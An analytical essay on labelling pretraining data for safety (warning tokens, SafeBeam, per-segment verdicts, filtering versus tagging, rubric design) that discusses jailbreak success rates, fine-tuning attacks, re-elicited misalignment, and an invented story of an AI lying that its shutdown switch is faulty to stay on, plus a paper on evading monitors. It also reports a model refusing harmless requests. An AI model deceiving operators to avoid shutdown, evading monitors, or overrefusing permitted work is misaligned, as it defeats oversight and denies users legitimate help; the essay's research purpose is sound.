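False alarms do much more damage when they all fall on one subject. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages about self-harm, of which 50 encourage it and 950 are helplines, memoirs and medical advice. A judge that tags all 1,000 as bad has perfect recall, but the model can't learn from these tags what separates encouragement from help. The simplest pattern that fits the tags is that self-harm is a bad subject. None of these pages follows the good token, so the model has no examples there of how to discuss self-harm kindly.

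The rubric behind SafeLM makes this mistake easy to make. Maini and colleagues instructed the judge to give 2 points out of 5 for a brief, indirect mention of political or religious beliefs, and 3 for stereotypes about social groups or brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crimes, even without details. A helpline's home page and a bigoted joke could therefore both score 3. This does limited damage when a 3 only leads to a rewrite, but it would do more if pages that scored 3 were given a warning tag.

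Scattered errors matter less. Some of the smaller judges that Maini and colleagues tried gave a 3 to a regional climate forecast, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity", and to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing "illegal activity". A few Christmas pages wrongly tagged as bad won't teach a model that Christmas is dangerous if thousands of others are tagged as good.

A model that has learned to avoid a subject might behave as SafeLM did in two cases reported by Li and colleagues, who built MedSafetyWorld. SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for a comfortable nappy, partly because it was a children's product. It also refused to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, calling this culturally inappropriate. The tags may not be the cause, however, because SafeLM's training text also included a great many refusals.

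### SafeLM's warning token

SafeLM tags only unsafe text. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning token at random positions in passages that the judge considered unsafe, making up 5% of each passage's length. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

The model learns to predict the warning, and a procedure called SafeBeam uses these predictions to steer its writing. The model drafts several continuations at once. At each step, SafeBeam checks how likely the warning is to come next in each draft, discards the half where it is most likely, and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

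SafeBeam uses only the order of these probabilities, which is better than using their absolute values because those are low even for unsafe text. The correct probability for the warning at any position is about 5% in a passage that is certainly unsafe and 1% in a passage with a one-in-five chance of being unsafe. SafeBeam always discards half of the drafts, so half survive even if all of them are harmful. If all of them are harmless but the model associates the warning with a particular subject, drafts that mention that subject will tend to be discarded.

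After harmless fine-tuning on maths problems, SafeLM's attack success rate was about 8%, compared with about 30% for a model that had standard pretraining and was first trained with the warning token during fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tags have to be introduced early. But the second model apparently also lacked SafeLM's rewritten documents and refusals, which would explain part of the gap. A model with those documents but no tags had a 20.0% attack success rate, so the tags and SafeBeam together probably account for around 12 of the 22 points.

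*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing more carefully. It introduced SafeLM's full set of treatments at the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. With SafeBeam, the model treated from the start was the safest after harmless fine-tuning. It refused slightly more ordinary requests, but the answers it gave were more often helpful. But the models treated later resisted a stronger, automated attack much better. Starting earlier also trains the model on more rewritten text and refusals, so these results don't isolate the effect of the tags.

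Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell safe text from unsafe text using the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked best on models trained with tags from the start. But the labels for this test came from the same rubric, so a good result shows that the model has learned the rubric's categories. If the rubric treats a mere mention of crime as unsafe, the model may have learned that too.

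### A verdict after every segment

Li and colleagues proposed a different design, Safety Reflection Pretraining, in June 2026. They split each document into segments of up to 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small safety classifier labels each segment as "safe" or as "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and they insert the label right after the segment. They follow each unsafe label with a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop there.

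The example answers used in post-training have verdicts in the same places. The finished model then evaluates its own text during generation and stops if it detects something unsafe, without needing a procedure like SafeBeam.

Li and colleagues compared this model with one that had verdicts only in post-training. Adding verdicts in pretraining raised recall on unsafe responses from 80.35% to 91.22% and lowered precision from 97.75% to 94.89%. For every 1,000 unsafe responses in the test, the model caught 912 instead of 804, and its false alarms rose from about 18 to 49. In ordinary use, where unsafe responses are rare, false alarms would make up a larger share of what it flags. The model didn't become too cautious, though, and gave helpful answers to 96.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for a model without any verdicts.

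Pretraining verdicts are not enough by themselves. Under one attack during use, the models complied with harmful requests this often:

| Where the model saw verdicts | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from post-training. Including verdicts in pretraining more than halves what remains after that, but has no effect if post-training drops the format. Maini and colleagues likewise mixed some tagged examples into SafeLM's post-training data.

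Giving verdicts more often, by using shorter segments, also helps. In tests on smaller models, the rate of unsafe compliance under the same attack was 21% with segments of up to 100 words, 27% with 200, 39% with 300 and 33% with 1,000. The shortest segments also had the lowest rate in two other sets of attacks, though the longer ones did not rank consistently.

The labels that worked so well in MedSafetyWorld were also regular verdicts. The model could presumably still work out the harmful answers, but it had learned to recognise them.

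### What makes a label accurate

A news article might quote a politician's racist speech and then condemn it. Tagging each sentence gives the quoted ones a bad token and the condemnation a good one. Each token is accurate if it fits the sentence that follows it.

If the judge considers the article unsafe, SafeLM will put warnings in the condemnation too. Li and colleagues point out that a warning may also come before the unsafe part, which they think is why SafeLM depends on SafeBeam. We can only expect such a label to fit the passage as a whole.

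If a verdict follows each segment, the model has to judge the quoted speech before it has read the condemnation. The verdict should be the one a careful reader would give at that point. A judge who had read the whole article might reasonably call the quoted speech safe, but the model can't learn to give a verdict that depends on text it hasn't seen.

A tag in front of a sentence has the opposite problem, because it is useful only if it adds to what the earlier text reveals about the next stretch of text, a condition Castillo and colleagues express in terms of information. In a document that is vile throughout, the fiftieth "bad" tag adds almost nothing, so training does little to make the model use it. The team therefore spliced training documents together from different sources, which makes the earlier text less predictive and the tag more useful.

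Labelling safe text as well as unsafe text makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If SafeLM's judge misses an unsafe passage, the passage has no warnings, like 95% of the positions in the passages it catches. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, the same mistake puts the word "safe" directly after unsafe text, so the model learns from a false example. A false alarm is also worse, because it teaches the model to stop in the middle of a harmless text. The benefits are that the model gets constant practice at telling safe text from unsafe text, and that safe text can't be confused with unchecked text because it has its own label.

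The labels therefore need to be accurate on both kinds of text in this design. (The special token that Minder and colleagues put in front of first-person reflections only marks a change of speaker, so it isn't a judgment that could be wrong.)

### The bad text is still in the model

One objection to tagging is that a model trained on bad text can still write it. The model learns what follows the bad token as thoroughly as what follows the good one, so anyone who can supply the bad token can prompt the model to write bad text.

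A developer who runs the model on its own servers can block the token. A developer who releases the model can delete the token first, although a determined user could look for an input with the same effect. A more basic reply is that a model needs some knowledge of abuse to avoid it, and the 4chan experiment supports this. But that reply applies only to conduct. If the bad text explains how to make a virus spread more easily, the knowledge itself is dangerous, and a tag does not remove it.

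Bad behaviour can also come back without the token. The best evidence concerns inoculation prompting, a related method in which developers fine-tune a model on bad examples under a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, then use the model without that prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that the behaviour can return under prompts that resemble the training prompt, mean the opposite, or share only a few words with it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour if it puts the network in a state closer to the one produced by the training prompt. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor.

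*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a design closer to a control tag, with a made-up "quarantine" token meant to confine the bad behaviour. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 with a normal prompt and 0.51 with a quarantine cue, but it also rose to 0.43 when the prompt suggested a simulation and 0.38 when it suggested a sandbox. Negating the original prompt often brought out the behaviour too.

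These experiments introduced the bad behaviour late in training, so tags that a model reads throughout pretraining may leak less. Even an imperfect barrier can be useful. *Conditional misalignment* cites an earlier report that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production setting.

Part of the difficulty is that a tag shares the model's input with everything the user writes. Castillo and colleagues describe a model with no tag as guessing what kind of text it is in, then predicting the next token accordingly:

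p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, kind) × p(kind | context)

The sum runs over all the kinds of text. Whoever writes the context controls the last term, so a few lines in the style of Reddit can make the model continue like Reddit. The surrounding text can outweigh even a tag meant to determine the kind of text, because the tag is only another token in the context.

Castillo and colleagues therefore gave their 3-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, a separate input for control signals. The part of the network that writes text can read these signals but can't alter them. There are 844 signals instead of one good and one bad tag. Each is for or against some feature of the coming text, and the researchers took these features from the internal activity of another language model. Hostile prompts that overcame the usual ways of steering comparable models failed against this one.

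The separate input protects against hostile text only while the developer controls that input, because its signals can steer the model towards harm as easily as away from it. The tests covered attacks on the model's inputs but not fine-tuning by an attacker.

Fine-tuning is the biggest weakness of Safety Reflection Pretraining. In their main tests, Li and colleagues assumed that the developer controls fine-tuning, mixes about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data, and prompts the fine-tuned model to begin with a verdict. Attack success was then 0% after fine-tuning on harmless examples and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful ones. Without the added examples and the prompt, those rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%.

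Tags offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the precautions. By contrast, the effect of O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter persisted through fine-tuning on the kind of text it had removed. A developer who plans to release the weights should filter out dangerous knowledge and use tags for conduct.

### Testing the labels

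An overall accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most for tagging. Li and colleagues tested three possible labellers on short requests and on responses to them, and reported safe and unsafe text separately:

| Labeller | Safe requests passed | Unsafe requests flagged | Safe responses passed | Unsafe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM's released classifier | 59.1% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 70.2% |
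| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 62.6% | 98.2% | 96.4% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.9% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 70.1% |

They chose Qwen3Guard, which wrongly flags 37% of safe requests but only 4% of safe responses. That seems sensible because pretraining documents look more like responses, but none of the test texts were ordinary web pages. SafeLM's classifier flags a lot of safe text, partly by design. When Maini and colleagues trained the larger classifiers, including the released one, they weighted errors on texts with any sign of harm 100 times as heavily as errors on harmless texts.

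A developer should make a table like this for each subject. In the invented example below, careful readers checked 1,000 random segments from each of three subjects:

| Subject | Bad segments | Of these, tagged bad | Harmless segments | Of these, tagged bad | Bad share under the good tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 10 | 8 | 990 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Self-harm | 50 | 48 | 950 | 600 | 0.6% |
| Immigration | 50 | 15 | 950 | 20 | 3.6% |

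The labeller does well on sport. On self-harm it catches nearly all the bad text, but it also tags most of the harmless text as bad, so the model will learn to avoid the subject. Fixing this requires a rubric based on how a text treats the subject. On immigration the labeller misses most of the bad text, perhaps because the contempt is politely worded. The tags barely help there, since 5% of all immigration segments are bad and 3.6% of those tagged good are still bad. Fixing this requires better recall.

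The developer should also randomly sample texts with each tag from the whole corpus. As in the audit of a filter, a few hundred texts tagged bad are enough, but the sample of texts tagged good has to be much larger.

The text shown to readers should match what the model has read when it reaches the tag. To check a verdict, they should read only the text before it. To check a tag in front of a sentence, they need the sentence and enough of the earlier text to understand it. For warnings scattered through a passage, they should read the whole passage and mark which parts are unsafe. If only one paragraph in ten is unsafe, the passages are too long.

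The name of a label needs checking too. To let people steer MANCELLE-3B by describing a behaviour in a sentence, Castillo and colleagues matched the sentence to written descriptions of the 844 signals. The resulting settings had a similarity of only 0.03 to settings derived from real examples of the behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match. The similarity rose to 0.41 after the researchers fitted a correction on other behaviours. A tag called "unsafe" could be just as far from what its name suggests.

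Once a small model has trained on the tags, the developer can test what it learned. The developer can write pairs of texts on the same subject, such as a helpline's advice and a post that encourages self-harm, and compare the probability the model gives the bad tag for each. If the two are about equal, the model has learned to tag text by its subject rather than by whether it is good or bad. The developer can also generate text after the good tag and compare the share of bad output with the share the contamination formula predicts. If the output is much worse than predicted, relabelling the corpus won't help much, because the model is carrying over patterns from text that already has the right tag.

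## What happens when one score serves different uses

Scoring a large corpus is expensive, so a developer who has scored one for a filter will be tempted to reuse the scores for tags or weights. Two studies provide evidence on how well that works. Korbak and colleagues compared the uses by giving every method the same scores. Minder and colleagues used SafeLM's classifier to flag documents for a new kind of treatment, then used the same flags to train a filtered model for comparison.

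### Three scorers and five ways to use them

Korbak and colleagues ran their comparison on three problems, each with its own automatic scorer. For toxic language, they used Detoxify, a small classifier that gives each sentence a probability of being toxic. For personal data, they used a program called Scrubadub to count names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in each sentence, then divided the count by the sentence's length in characters. For computer code, they used a style checker to count violations of PEP8, Python's style guide, per character. Their models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

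Besides filtering, tagging and weighting, they tried penalising, where the model trains normally on good sentences and learns to make each token in bad ones less likely. They also tried a second form of weighting, in which text counts for more only if it scores better than predicted from the text before it.

The researchers tested behaviour by having each model write 4,096 short texts from scratch and grading them with the scorer used in training. They tested ability by measuring how far each model's predictions were from those of a much stronger model, GPT-3 for ordinary text and Codex for code.

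Ordinary training gave an average toxicity of 0.0141, and tags cut this to 0.0011. Filtering ranked first or second for behaviour on all three problems, and it beat tags on code style. But on personal data and code style, it also moved the model's predictions further from the stronger model's than any other method. Both forms of weighting improved behaviour only slightly and still reduced ability considerably. Penalising worked very well on toxic language but helped little with the other two problems.

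Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight tests of language understanding. These are the average results:

| Use of the score in pretraining | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tagging | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Penalising | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Weighting by score | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Weighting by score minus prediction | 66.0 | 72.7 |

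A network with no pretraining scored 53.4 on the same tests, so the toxicity model with plain weighting kept only about a quarter of the usual gain from pretraining.

For code, how well filtering performs depends on the measure. On a test of whether programs work, filtering was the only method that caught up with ordinary training when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. When models are scored by their distance from Codex, any change of style counts as a loss, including the tidier style the training was meant to produce.

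Results on hostile prompts were also mixed. Another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would elicit toxic text. The worst one it found drew an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the tagged one and 0.008 from the penalised one. On personal data, tagging was still much better than ordinary training on average, but its worst prompt drew 0.058 detections per character, against 0.036 for the worst prompt under ordinary training. That prompt for the tagged model was a list of email addresses, after which another address is by far the most likely continuation. A good tag offers less protection in such a context, as the odds form of the contamination formula predicts.

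### Each use needed its own cut-off

The scores were the same, but the settings were not. For filtering, Korbak and colleagues averaged the sentence scores over each document and kept the best quarter of documents. The model then made four passes over that quarter to reach the same number of training tokens. For tagging, they judged each sentence or line of code on its own:

| Problem | Filtering: highest average kept | Tagging: highest score with a good tag |
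|---|---|---|
| Toxic language (probability) | 0.00078 | 0.00056 |
| Personal data (detections per character) | 0.000286 | 0 |
| Code style (breaches per character) | 0.00236 | 0 |

A single detection of personal data was enough to tag a sentence as bad. Scrubadub counts people's names, so a filter that strict would presumably have removed most of the corpus. The filter actually used was only slightly more lenient. A 50-character sentence with one email address scores 0.02, and a document containing that sentence must have about 70 sentences, with the rest clean, for its average to fall below the cut-off.

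Filtering and tagging can treat the same document very differently, as two invented examples of 300 sentences each show. In the first, every sentence has a toxicity score of 0.0007. The filter keeps the document, but tagging marks all 300 sentences as bad. In the second, 299 sentences score 0.0004 and one, an insult, scores 0.9. The average is 0.0034, so the filter removes the whole document, while tagging marks only the insult as bad and the other 299 sentences as good.

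Korbak and colleagues varied the cut-off for both filtering and tagging and looked at the effect on behaviour and ability. With filtering, a stricter cut-off leaves less text to repeat more times. Keeping the best quarter of the documents means four passes over them, and keeping only the best 5% would mean twenty. With tagging, a stricter cut-off only changes labels, and the model still trains on everything once, so they could give the good tag to only about the safest 5% of sentences.

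Penalising also hurt language understanding in the toxicity models but not in the others. This may be because the toxicity models trained against single sentences selected with the filter's cut-off of 0.00078, some of which had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, whereas the personal-data models trained only against sentences with a detection. *DETER* uses a high-precision cut-off for its negative examples to avoid this kind of damage.

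### Why weighting did so badly

The settings suggest that the poor results for weighting may be due to how the weights were set rather than to upweighting in general. Each sentence was weighted by exp(s/β), where s is the negative of its toxicity, its detections per character or its breaches per character. For toxic language, β was 1, so a sentence that Detoxify gives a toxicity score of 1 has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, compared with 1 for a perfectly clean sentence. The model therefore still learns a good deal from the most toxic sentences.

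For personal data and code, β was 10, so the 50-character sentence with an email address gets a weight of exp(−0.002), or 0.998. Although tagging marks that sentence as clearly bad, weighting treats it almost exactly like a clean one, so it's unsurprising that behaviour hardly changed.

Korbak and colleagues chose β by comparing results, so steeper weights may have done worse. The loss of ability is harder to explain, because weights so close to 1 should produce nearly the same model as ordinary training. For toxic language, batch size may be a cause. Both weighted models trained in batches 16 times as large as the other models did, so they received a sixteenth as many updates from the same amount of text. On personal data, where every model used the same batch size, the gap in language understanding was much smaller.

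A developer who wants to use such scores for weighting has to rescale them first, for instance by converting them to percentile ranks. The comparison therefore shows that these raw scores made poor weights, but it is little evidence about whether good weights would work.

### The scorer graded its own pupils

Because the same program scored the training text and graded the output, any systematic error affects both. If Detoxify misses politely worded contempt, the model trains on it as good text, and the test misses it again in the model's output. If Detoxify scores a dialect as abusive, a model can improve its grade by avoiding that dialect. A model with a toxicity score of 0.0011 has learned to write text that Detoxify scores as low in toxicity. That text is probably less toxic, but measuring how much less would require another grader.

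This also affects the comparison between uses, because the method that follows the scorer most closely gains the most from its mistakes. Sentence tags use the scorer in more detail than a document average does, so tagging's lead over filtering on toxic language might shrink with an independent grader. The code results, where filtering produced better behaviour than tagging, are less exposed to this problem because breaking a PEP8 rule is more or less what the style checker detects.

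The experiment also never varied the number of errors in the scores, so it can't show which use a worse scorer would harm most. It does show that one scorer can support several uses with different settings.

### Choosing where to add comments

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder and colleagues tried to give a model good values by inserting reflections into about a tenth of the documents in their corpus. A reflection is a first-person comment on the document so far, averaging 53 tokens. Another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the reflections. Its prompt included a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, harm and privacy.

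SafeLM added a reflection to every document that its classifier gave a harm score of 3 or more, and to a random sample of the other documents totaling the same number of tokens.

In the audit with Claude Opus 4.6, only 2.7% of the documents at the top of the classifier's scale proved severe, and 61% were benign. Lower bands did badly too. Claude gave a lower score to 85% of the documents at 3 and 98% of those at 4. A document that drops from 4 to 3 still belongs among the flagged ones, so these figures give a range for precision at the cut-off:

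| Classifier's score | Share of all documents | Share that Claude would also flag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 4 | 1.0% | at least 2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.7% to 39% |
| All flagged | 4.7% | about 10% to 38% |

Minder and colleagues kept the cut-off at 3 because, in their method, a false alarm adds a reflection to harmless text, while a missed document gets no treatment. False alarms may be even less harmful than this suggests, because the method also adds reflections to harmless text deliberately, and in small-scale tests, versions that annotated only the flagged documents or only the unflagged ones did worse. The classifier's score doesn't reach the finished model either, because a stronger model writes the reflection from the text. If the classifier flags a safety data sheet as severe, the model trains on the data sheet followed by a brief comment on it.

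False alarms use computing time. Writing 51.4 million reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as training the 3-billion-parameter model on them.

The classifier's recall is still unknown. Only 3 of 1,000 documents scored 3 or 4 deserved a higher score, but the classifier had already flagged all 1,000, so this result doesn't measure how many harmful documents it missed. A harmful document below the cut-off had about a 6% chance of getting a reflection through the random sample. Otherwise, the model trained on it as ordinary text.

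### The same flags as a filter

Minder and colleagues trained a filtered model that learned nothing from the flagged documents, which made up 27.6 billion of its 500 billion tokens. The classifier's decisions were final because no stronger model reviewed the text afterward. By Claude's standard, between 62% and 90% of the removed documents were false alarms. The corpus also repeated its best documents two to seven times, and every copy received the same score, so one false alarm could remove up to seven copies of a good page.

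This probably did little damage, since false alarms were only 3% or 4% of documents. Misses are more likely to have spoiled the comparison. If 1% of the unflagged documents deserved a score of 3 or more, the filter's recall was between 32% and 65%. It would then have reduced the harmful share of the corpus from between 1.4% and 2.7% to 1%, which is too small a reduction to expect a large change in a model's behaviour.

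Minder and colleagues tested whether models choose the action that fits the constitution, using 678 questions with four options each. Smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, gave these results after identical post-training:

| Pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% |
| Filtered | 30% |
| Reflections only at the end | 28% |
| Reflections throughout | 37% |
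| Reflections throughout and again at the end | 36% |

Guessing would score 25%. The filtered model's four-point lead over the ordinary model could be chance, and at the larger scale the filtered model fell behind the model that had reflections only at the end. At that scale, the ordinary model scored 55.2% and the model with reflections throughout scored 66.7%.

The researchers also gave the larger models moral dilemmas to see which values they prioritized, and compared each model's priorities with an order that another language model had derived from the constitution. The two models with reflections throughout agreed with that order on 65% and 75% of pairs of values. The others, including the filtered one, agreed on 28% to 32%. Chance agreement would be 50%, but with only 16 values to rank, none of these figures differs reliably from chance on its own.

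The results on attacks have been the most disputed. In an earlier post on the smaller models, Minder and colleagues reported that filtering left the model as safe as ordinary training did, or slightly less safe. A reader asked whether an inaccurate filter might explain this. The team replied that the classifier was "far from perfect" and that some of the error bars overlapped, but maintained that filtering brought no clear benefit. The reader also pointed to a test of persuasively worded requests, in which attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the ordinary model and 6% against the filtered one. This test has 50 prompts in the later paper, and if the earlier version had as many, the difference is three prompts.

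Minder and colleagues explain the result differently, suggesting in the post that a model benefits from reading harmful content alongside moral commentary. One experiment seems to support them. When they kept the reflections but stopped the model from learning to predict the flagged documents, it did about as well on the constitution questions as the ordinary model. But most flagged documents were harmless by Claude's standard, so the change mostly kept the model from learning to predict harmless text. A model may have to learn to predict a text, harmful or not, before it can learn much from a comment on it.

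We can therefore learn little from the filtered model about what a good filter would do. A better comparison would have taken little extra work, because the model that wrote the reflections had already read part of every flagged document. It could have given each one a second score, and the researchers could then have returned the obvious false alarms to the filtered corpus. They would still have needed a separate check for misses.

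SafeLM's developers used the same classifier to choose text for rewriting and for refusals. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sound sensitive. When they replaced its post-training with their own, the rate fell to 17.3%, though attacks succeeded more often. Because the pretraining was the same in both cases, false alarms in the pretraining scores can't be the main cause of the excess refusals.

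### What a developer can reuse

Developers can sometimes reuse a score's ranking of documents for a new purpose. Detoxify's ranking was good enough for both filtering and tagging. SafeLM's classifier is less promising, because documents scored 5 may be no more likely to deserve a flag than documents scored 3. A developer who wants a narrow conduct filter that removes a document only if it has at least an 80% chance of being bad can't get one by raising the cut-off, because even at 5, at most 39% of the documents are harmful enough. The same classifier still works well enough for placing reflections.

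The ranking of documents also depends on the unit of text being scored. Suppose document A has 100 sentences with a toxicity of 0.002 each, and document B has 99 sentences at 0.0004 and one at 0.15. A has a slightly higher average toxicity, but B contains by far the most toxic sentence. Averaging suits a developer who cares about general tone, while someone worried about a single dangerous passage should rank by the worst sentence. Storing the sentence scores is worthwhile because a developer can always use them to compute an average, which doesn't preserve the individual scores.

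Cut-offs should not carry over at all, because the same mistake has a different result in each use:

| Use of the flag | A harmless data sheet that gets flagged | An abusive page that gets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model learns nothing from it | The model learns to imitate it |
| Tagging | The model learns it as bad text | The model learns it as good text |
| Penalising | The model learns to avoid it | The model learns to imitate it |
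| Reflections | The model learns it, plus a comment | The model learns to imitate it, usually with no comment |

Auditing the flagged documents was enough for placing reflections, but before using the same flags to remove documents, a developer should read a sample of the documents that scored 2. These make up 8.2% of the corpus, nearly twice the flagged share, and are the most likely to include documents that the flags missed.

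## Writing the definition of alignment for a given use

A developer can change a cut-off in a minute, but changing the rubric means scoring the corpus again. Before writing one, the developer has to decide what the judge should find out about each document, which depends on what will happen to the document afterwards:

- For removal, would training on this text give the model something it should not have?
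- For upweighting, does the text show conduct that the model should copy?
- For tagging, should the model write this when someone asks it for good text?

### Four documents under three rubrics

In this invented example, three developers all worry that a model might deceive the people who run it. One removes documents, one weights them and one tags them. They score the same four texts:

- **A short story** narrated by an AI that runs a cargo port. It tells its operators that the shutdown switch is faulty, they believe it, and it stays on.
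- **A research paper** on deception by AI systems. It reports that several models hid their plans from a monitor, and an appendix lists the phrasings that the monitor failed to catch.
- **A transcript** in which an assistant deletes a table of customer orders by mistake. The user hasn't noticed. The assistant reports it anyway, says that the user may be relying on those orders, and offers to restore them.
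- **A washing-machine manual.**

The removal score is the chance that a text teaches a working way to evade oversight. Its cut-off is 2%, the same as for dangerous biology. The upweighting score s runs from −2 to +2 and gives a text a weight of exp(s). The tagging score is the chance that a careful reader would accept the text as good output, and a text needs a score of 0.9 to get the good tag.

| Document | Removal | Upweighting | Tagging |
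|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.01, keep | −1, weight 0.37 | 0.50, bad tag |
| Research paper | 0.30, remove | 0, weight 1 | 0.95, good tag |
| Transcript | below 0.01, keep | +2, weight 7.4 | 0.97, good tag |
| Manual | below 0.01, keep | 0, weight 1 | 0.99, good tag |

Under the removal rubric, the story stays in the corpus because a model could lie about a switch without having read about it. For upweighting, it gets −1 because the AI successfully deceives people, but not −2, because half of its readers take it as a warning. Because readers are split, it scores 0.50 for tagging, so it gets a bad tag. This may make the villains that the model writes after the good tag slightly duller.

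The paper is well meant, but its appendix might help a model get past a monitor. The list in the appendix may be useless against any other monitor, so the paper scores only 0.30 for removal, which is still far above the cut-off. A developer who removes the paper also loses a text that would help a model assist with safety research. The paper gets 0 for upweighting because it analyses deception without showing or recommending conduct to copy. It gets the good tag because a researcher might reasonably ask for such an analysis. A stricter developer could tag the appendix separately as bad.

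The transcript gets +2 because the assistant could easily have kept quiet but spoke up and gave a reason for doing so. A removal filter only has to keep the transcript, but the keyword filter that Tice and colleagues used to remove text about AI would probably have removed it, along with the story and the paper.

No single score could produce this table, whatever the cut-offs, as long as a higher score always means better treatment. The paper would have to score below the story to be removed while the story is kept, but above the story to be given more weight.

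The conflict comes entirely from the appendix. Without it, all three developers could use one score that puts the story lowest, the paper and the manual in the middle, and the transcript highest. One general score therefore does the most damage in a corpus with many documents that are both respectable and dangerous, such as virology papers.

### Choices the rubric has to settle

A text can give information about something bad, depict someone doing it, or endorse it. A filter for dangerous knowledge should be based on the information, because an article that prints a recipe to condemn it still gives readers the recipe. Upweighting should be based on the conduct depicted and how the text treats it. For tagging, the judge should consider what the writer is using the words to do, so that a reply quoting an insult to rebut it doesn't count as an insult.

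Judges often get that last distinction wrong. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on hateful or false statements and on replies that challenged them. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as hateful language in the writer's own voice. When asked directly whether each text was hateful or misinforming, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had misclassified in this way and 5% of those it had classified correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. GPT-4 is long out of date, but developers still score corpora with small classifiers. Perspective, the scorer from the 4chan experiment, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech. A rubric for tagging should explain the distinction and include examples of both.

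The rubric also has to specify where neutral text goes. A manual, for example, belongs at the harmless end of a scale used to remove documents, in the middle of one used to upweight them, and near the top of one used to tag them. If the tagging rubric reserved the good tag for admirable text, the training data would contain no manuals with that tag, and a model prompted with it would have no examples of how to write one.

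The unit of text matters most for the transcript. A weight of 7.4 on the whole document also applies to the part where the assistant deletes the orders. The developer could instead keep the deletion as context but switch off the loss on it. With tags on each segment, the deletion gets a bad tag and the report a good one, and this trains the model to admit a mistake after making one. But the judge still has to see the deletion when it scores the report, or it can't tell what the assistant is being honest about.

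How to treat doubtful documents should depend on the use. A developer who is filtering documents should remove the doubtful ones if the filter is for dangerous knowledge, but keep them if it is for conduct. If the score is used to weight documents, one that may or may not be a good example should get a weight of 1. If it is used to tag them, a doubtful document can usually be tagged as bad, unless most of the doubtful documents are about one subject.

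The judge should not make these decisions itself. If the rubric encourages caution, the judge may report a 10% chance of harm for documents where the true chance is 1%. A developer who then applies a cut-off of 2% removes all of those documents, because the caution has been counted twice. Missing scores also need a rule. In *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), a project that labels documents for many properties at once, commercial models sometimes refused to label problematic documents, so people labelled a small number by hand. A pipeline that treats a refusal as a score of zero would keep some of the worst text in the corpus.

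With these choices made, the core of each rubric is short. For the three developers it might read:

- **Removal:** "Estimate the probability that this text teaches a working way to evade the monitoring of an AI system. Go by what a reader could learn, whatever the author's purpose. Fiction and criticism count if they contain a method. Merely discussing the subject does not. Report your honest estimate and do not raise it to be safe."
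- **Upweighting:** "Give +2 if someone has a real opportunity to deceive, declines it, and gives a reason that applies elsewhere. Give +1 if the text supports honesty without showing such a choice. Give 0 if honesty plays no part, however polite the text is, or if the text only reports or analyses deception. Give −1 if a character deceives others and the text leaves open whether that was right. Give −2 if the text presents deception as right."
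- **Tagging:** "Estimate the probability that a careful reader would be content for the model to write this passage at this point in the text. Quoting, depicting or analysing deception is acceptable. Encouraging the reader to admire or practise it is not."

### SafeLM's scoring prompt

Maini and colleagues published the full prompt behind SafeLM's 0–5 harm score. The judge's task differs from all of these, because the prompt has it assess a text's "appropriateness for public use, educational environments, or general audiences". A school would want to know this when choosing what to put on its website.

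Under a literal reading of the prompt, the manual and the transcript both get 0. The story probably gets 0 or 1, because nobody in it swears, fights or breaks the law. The paper might get 2 for touching on a controversial topic. Any text with nothing unsafe in it gets 0, so the scores don't reflect that the transcript is better than the manual.

Higher up the scale, the prompt mixes information, depiction and endorsement. A 4 covers both encouraging self-harm and "detailed references to illegal activities", which many court reports contain. A 5 covers hate speech, instructions for illegal acts and the disclosure of personal data. The prompt's one worked example, a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government, gets a 4. That sentence deserves a bad tag, but a filter for dangerous knowledge could safely keep it because it doesn't explain how to overthrow a government.

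A historian might quote the same sentence. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to understand the context and tone, but no rule for quotations. The safety rubric by Idahl and colleagues is clearer. It distinguishes discussing a harmful topic for education from promoting it, and it lists historical discussions of sensitive topics under "mild concerns", the second-safest of five levels.

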